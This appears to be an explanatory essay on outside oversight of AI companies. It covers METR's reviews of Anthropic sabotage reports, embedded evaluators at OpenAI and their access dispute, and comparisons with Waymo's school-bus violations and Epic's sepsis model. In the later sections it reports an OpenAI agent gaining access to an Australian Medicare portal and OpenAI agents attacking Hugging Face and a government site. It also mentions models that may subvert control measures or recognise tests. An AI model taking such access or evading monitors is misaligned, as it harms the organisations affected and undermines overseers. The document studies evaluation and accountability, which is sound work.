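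Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines the version of 11 February. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It found most of the evidence clearly presented but wanted more analysis in some places. It also worried that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the results.

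Anthropic sent METR a revised version on 3 March. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the two versions on 12 March, with an appendix explaining how they differed. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision, and promised another review if the final changes affected its opinion. METR followed a similar procedure in May when it reviewed Anthropic's argument about models that automate AI research.

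These reviews led Anthropic to revise its reports, but they came too late to affect the releases. Customers had been using Claude Opus 4.6 since February. A reviewer who finds a weak argument after release can get the company to improve it, but would need much stronger evidence to get the model withdrawn.

### Why evaluators want to work inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testers who receive a finished model arrive too late. They could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. They also can't judge a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use, by questioning a model. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the same access as employees.

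When Apollo published this on 29 September 2026, two companies had already promised something similar. Anthropic had pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access, and on 12 September Sam Altman said OpenAI would match the pledge. Anthropic let in staff from METR in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
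|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them, and whether OpenAI could detect this | Six people for four months; approved staff only, unless OpenAI agrees |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations | Six weeks; no public results about models used only inside the company |
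| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens while OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the other three questions.

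OpenAI can withhold information that it considers technically infeasible to share, or too sensitive for security or intellectual property reasons. It can also request redactions, but not solely to hide an unfavourable finding. Apollo, as quoted by thezvi, says it can tell readers how any redactions affect its conclusions.

Conversations with staff are harder to use. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that the monitors failed for two days during a training run. Apollo can't publish this unless it verifies it independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If the monitoring logs cover those days, Apollo can check the engineer's claim against them. If it can't get the logs and OpenAI won't confirm the claim, Apollo can report that OpenAI refused and explain how this limits its conclusions.

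There are reasons for such a rule, since the engineer could be wrong or could accidentally reveal a commercial secret. But the rules also require Apollo to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it and is not on the approved list. An employee who wants to report a failure that their managers have ignored may not want those managers to know.

Apollo's terms are still better than those OpenAI offered METR and Redwood Research in the summer, because Apollo has more people, more time and the right to explain the gaps in its work. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the earlier exercise, which ran from 21 July to 11 August with one researcher from each organisation. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose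 what OpenAI had redacted.

### Is this "employee-like" access?

OpenAI's critics think the arrangement falls well short of Altman's promise. In an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. She said employees help an evaluator find blind spots. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

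Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Transluce does not consider its access employee-level, and that Apollo had said earlier that its own terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. These statements carry more weight than the complaints of OpenAI's critics because both organisations had agreed to take part and had reason to make the project sound worthwhile.

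METR's proposal in October asked for less than unlimited access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes it as asking for what "an employee studying similar questions would typically have". OpenAI could answer that its own employees can't see everything either, and by that standard a company might fairly keep an evaluator away from its sales contracts or an unrelated model design. But an employee studying alignment could normally ask a colleague about a strange result without first getting permission, so OpenAI's arrangement doesn't meet even this version of the promise.

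Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, also objects that the company controls too much of what the assessors investigate. thezvi objects more specifically that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. That kind of question was at issue when two employees warned executives about monitoring earlier in 2026. Apollo could establish that models rarely attempt subversion and still not know whether OpenAI's managers respond properly to warnings.

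The dispute became public in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had treated the whole assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that Mark Chen, who leads OpenAI's research, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access. Chen also said he was disappointed by an attempt to influence decisions during negotiations. The assessors had access to OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, along with transcripts, monitors and staff, and Apollo could ask for more.

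Chen and Meinke could both be describing the access accurately. OpenAI's largest run could contain a huge amount of evidence and still be only one part of one model's training. Apollo planned to start with training, so a single run would be a reasonable place to begin if OpenAI widened the access later. But a single run can't show what models do when staff use them, so Apollo would need more access to answer all four of its questions. Nightingale thinks Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

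Neither side has publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused. A list of refused requests, with the date and reason for each refusal, would help outsiders judge the disagreement far more than further argument about the phrase "employee-like".

### Waymo and the school buses

An evaluator inside OpenAI depends on the company for nearly all its evidence, but a school district in Texas had its own cameras. When an American school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must wait. Cameras on the Austin Independent School District's buses filmed robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo driving past stopped buses.

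The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had opened an investigation in October 2025 after a video showed similar behaviour in Atlanta. Waymo changed its software and told NHTSA that it had finished updating all affected vehicles on 17 November. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that the Austin district wrote three days later that five more violations had occurred that month after software updates. The district asked Waymo to stop driving around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law.

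Waymo refused. It formally recalled the software on 10 December, and *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 3,067. The recall covered the update Waymo had already installed, so no cars had to go to a garage. By late January, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported 23 violations in Austin and nine in Atlanta, where the count went back to May 2025. The Austin district said violations had continued after the recall.

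CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, as saying in the company's defence that there had been no collisions in these incidents and that its cars handled school buses better than human drivers did. He pointed out that people in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year.

Those numbers don't establish who drives better, because there are far more human drivers than Waymos. Suppose human drivers encountered a stopped bus five million times a year and passed it illegally 10,000 times, or once in every 500 encounters. With 24 violations, Waymo would have a lower rate only if its cars had encountered more than 12,000 stopped buses in the same area and period. The district's cameras can count violations, but Waymo has the records of how often its cars stopped correctly.

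The district also raised an objection that these records could not settle. Its lawyer wrote that the district could not let Waymo endanger students while the company tried to fix the problem. Waymo was comparing its cars with human drivers, but the district wanted them to stop for every bus, so a car could be safer than the average driver and still not meet the district's standard.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, opened its own investigation on 23 January 2026. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) describes the board's preliminary findings about an incident on 12 January. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and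 the car drove on. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus.

A bus camera alone could not have shown that exchange. An engineer who saw only the video might have spent weeks looking for a software fault, even though the company also had to find out why its assistant gave the wrong answer.

On 6 November NHTSA opened another inquiry, a recall query, into whether the fix had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA says most of the incidents it had counted occurred after the update, but it has not published the total. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* adds that the agency wants to find the causes of the later incidents. Waymo responded that it has received no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny.

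The update may have made a difference even though most of the incidents came after it. If there had been 20 incidents in the three months before the update and 30 in the year after, 60% would have come afterwards, but the monthly rate would have fallen by more than half. Waymo's answer is also incomplete, because a citation requires someone to see the violation and issue a ticket, and schools close for the summer. NHTSA's inquiry shows that the regulator was unwilling to close the case on the company's word that it had fixed the fault, though the inquiry is not a finding against Waymo.

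### A hospital tests a sepsis warning

Epic, which sells patient-record software to many American hospitals, also sold a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Andrew Wong and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

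Wong and colleagues measured how well Epic's model distinguished patients who developed sepsis from those who did not. They used the "area under the curve", which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model would reach 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but Wong and colleagues found 0.63.

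They also tested an alert level within Epic's recommended range. At that level, the model missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis and flagged 18% of all patients in the study. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, so a hospital could give its nurses a lot of extra work and still miss most cases.

The timing of the predictions explains part of the difference. Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before sepsis began. When they included scores from up to three hours afterwards, the result rose to 0.80, close to Epic's figures. The model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often place because they already suspect sepsis. A score based on such an order can look accurate in a study without giving the doctor any warning.

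Epic objected that hospitals need to adjust the model to their own patients before using it. That is a fair point about a single hospital, and Wong and colleagues' result did not mean that the model would perform equally badly everywhere. But a hospital still could not rely on Epic's figures without running its own test.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on antibiotic orders, and recommended that hospitals train it on their own data before use. Outsiders had found a lower score and identified enough of the cause for Epic to act on it.

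The hospital could also switch the product off without first persuading Epic, an advantage the Austin school district lacked. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues wrote in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital had deactivated the model in April 2020, when the pandemic changed its mix of patients and caused spurious alerts.

### Nobody had told Australia

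The bus cameras and the hospital's records gave outsiders a reason to question a designer. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this in August and reported it in September. A hearing followed in October.

From June to August, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and better monitoring might have shortened that delay. Monitoring would not have helped with the second delay, from August to September, when OpenAI knew but the Australians did not. Shortening that one would have required a rule on how soon OpenAI had to tell the people affected, even if it was still investigating.

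A company may need time to confirm what happened, since a false report could trigger a costly response. But the portal's operator could have checked its own logs and might have found something OpenAI could not see. Until it knew about the access, it could not challenge OpenAI's account, decide whether the portal was safe to keep open, or ask for the agent to be shut down. By the October hearing, people could ask why the notice had taken so long, but it was too late for an earlier warning to help.

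ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists the hacking of an Australian government website among a wave of admissions that followed the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders might have learned much less if OpenAI's agents had attacked only organisations that kept quiet.

### Independence and the power to stop

The school district was more independent of Waymo than Apollo is of OpenAI. It could film a public road without Waymo's permission and publish the results without a redaction process. But it could not see the message to the remote assistant. An embedded evaluator might see such records every day, as long as the company keeps allowing it.

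Money can make this dependence worse. In Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian asks who will pay for evaluators' work. A firm that relies on AI companies for its next contract has a reason to judge them gently. METR took no payment for its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but it still needed OpenAI to give it access. Goodfire's position is more awkward, because its work is mainly meant to help OpenAI's researchers and OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined the offer, and its advice may be very useful, but a customer should not treat that advice as an independent audit.

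OpenAI has rules for its assessors on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. These can help when an evaluator hopes for a job at the company, but the company still controls access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), companies let METR examine their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, then approved which non-public information it could disclose. METR probably learned more than it could have without their cooperation, but readers had to trust it about evidence they could not see.

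A public investigator can avoid some of this bargaining because it has legal powers to obtain records. The NTSB could learn about the remote assistant without first agreeing with Waymo on which findings it could publish. California may get similar access to OpenAI's records through the courts. In November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit is slow, and the model may be obsolete before the trial, but OpenAI can't end the case by declining to extend a pilot.

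Outsiders who have evidence may also lack the power to act on it. The NTSB can recommend changes to Waymo but can't order them, while NHTSA can order a recall. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic made the decision. OpenAI's new assessors can publish reports but have no announced power to stop a training run or a release.

There is a good argument against giving outside evaluators a veto over releases. They could block a useful model because of a weak test, and would lose little if the delay proved unnecessary. Companies might also share less with evaluators who could use any embarrassing discovery to stop a release. A regulator that can order a halt at least has to justify the order publicly, and the company can challenge it in court.

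OpenAI could make the assessors' advice count without giving them a veto. Under its training guidelines, it already expects a team to show that a run is safe enough to continue. If Apollo reports that it could not reach a conclusion, OpenAI could treat that part of the safety case as unproven until someone supplies the missing evidence. It could then no longer count a review that never got enough access as a sign that nothing was wrong.
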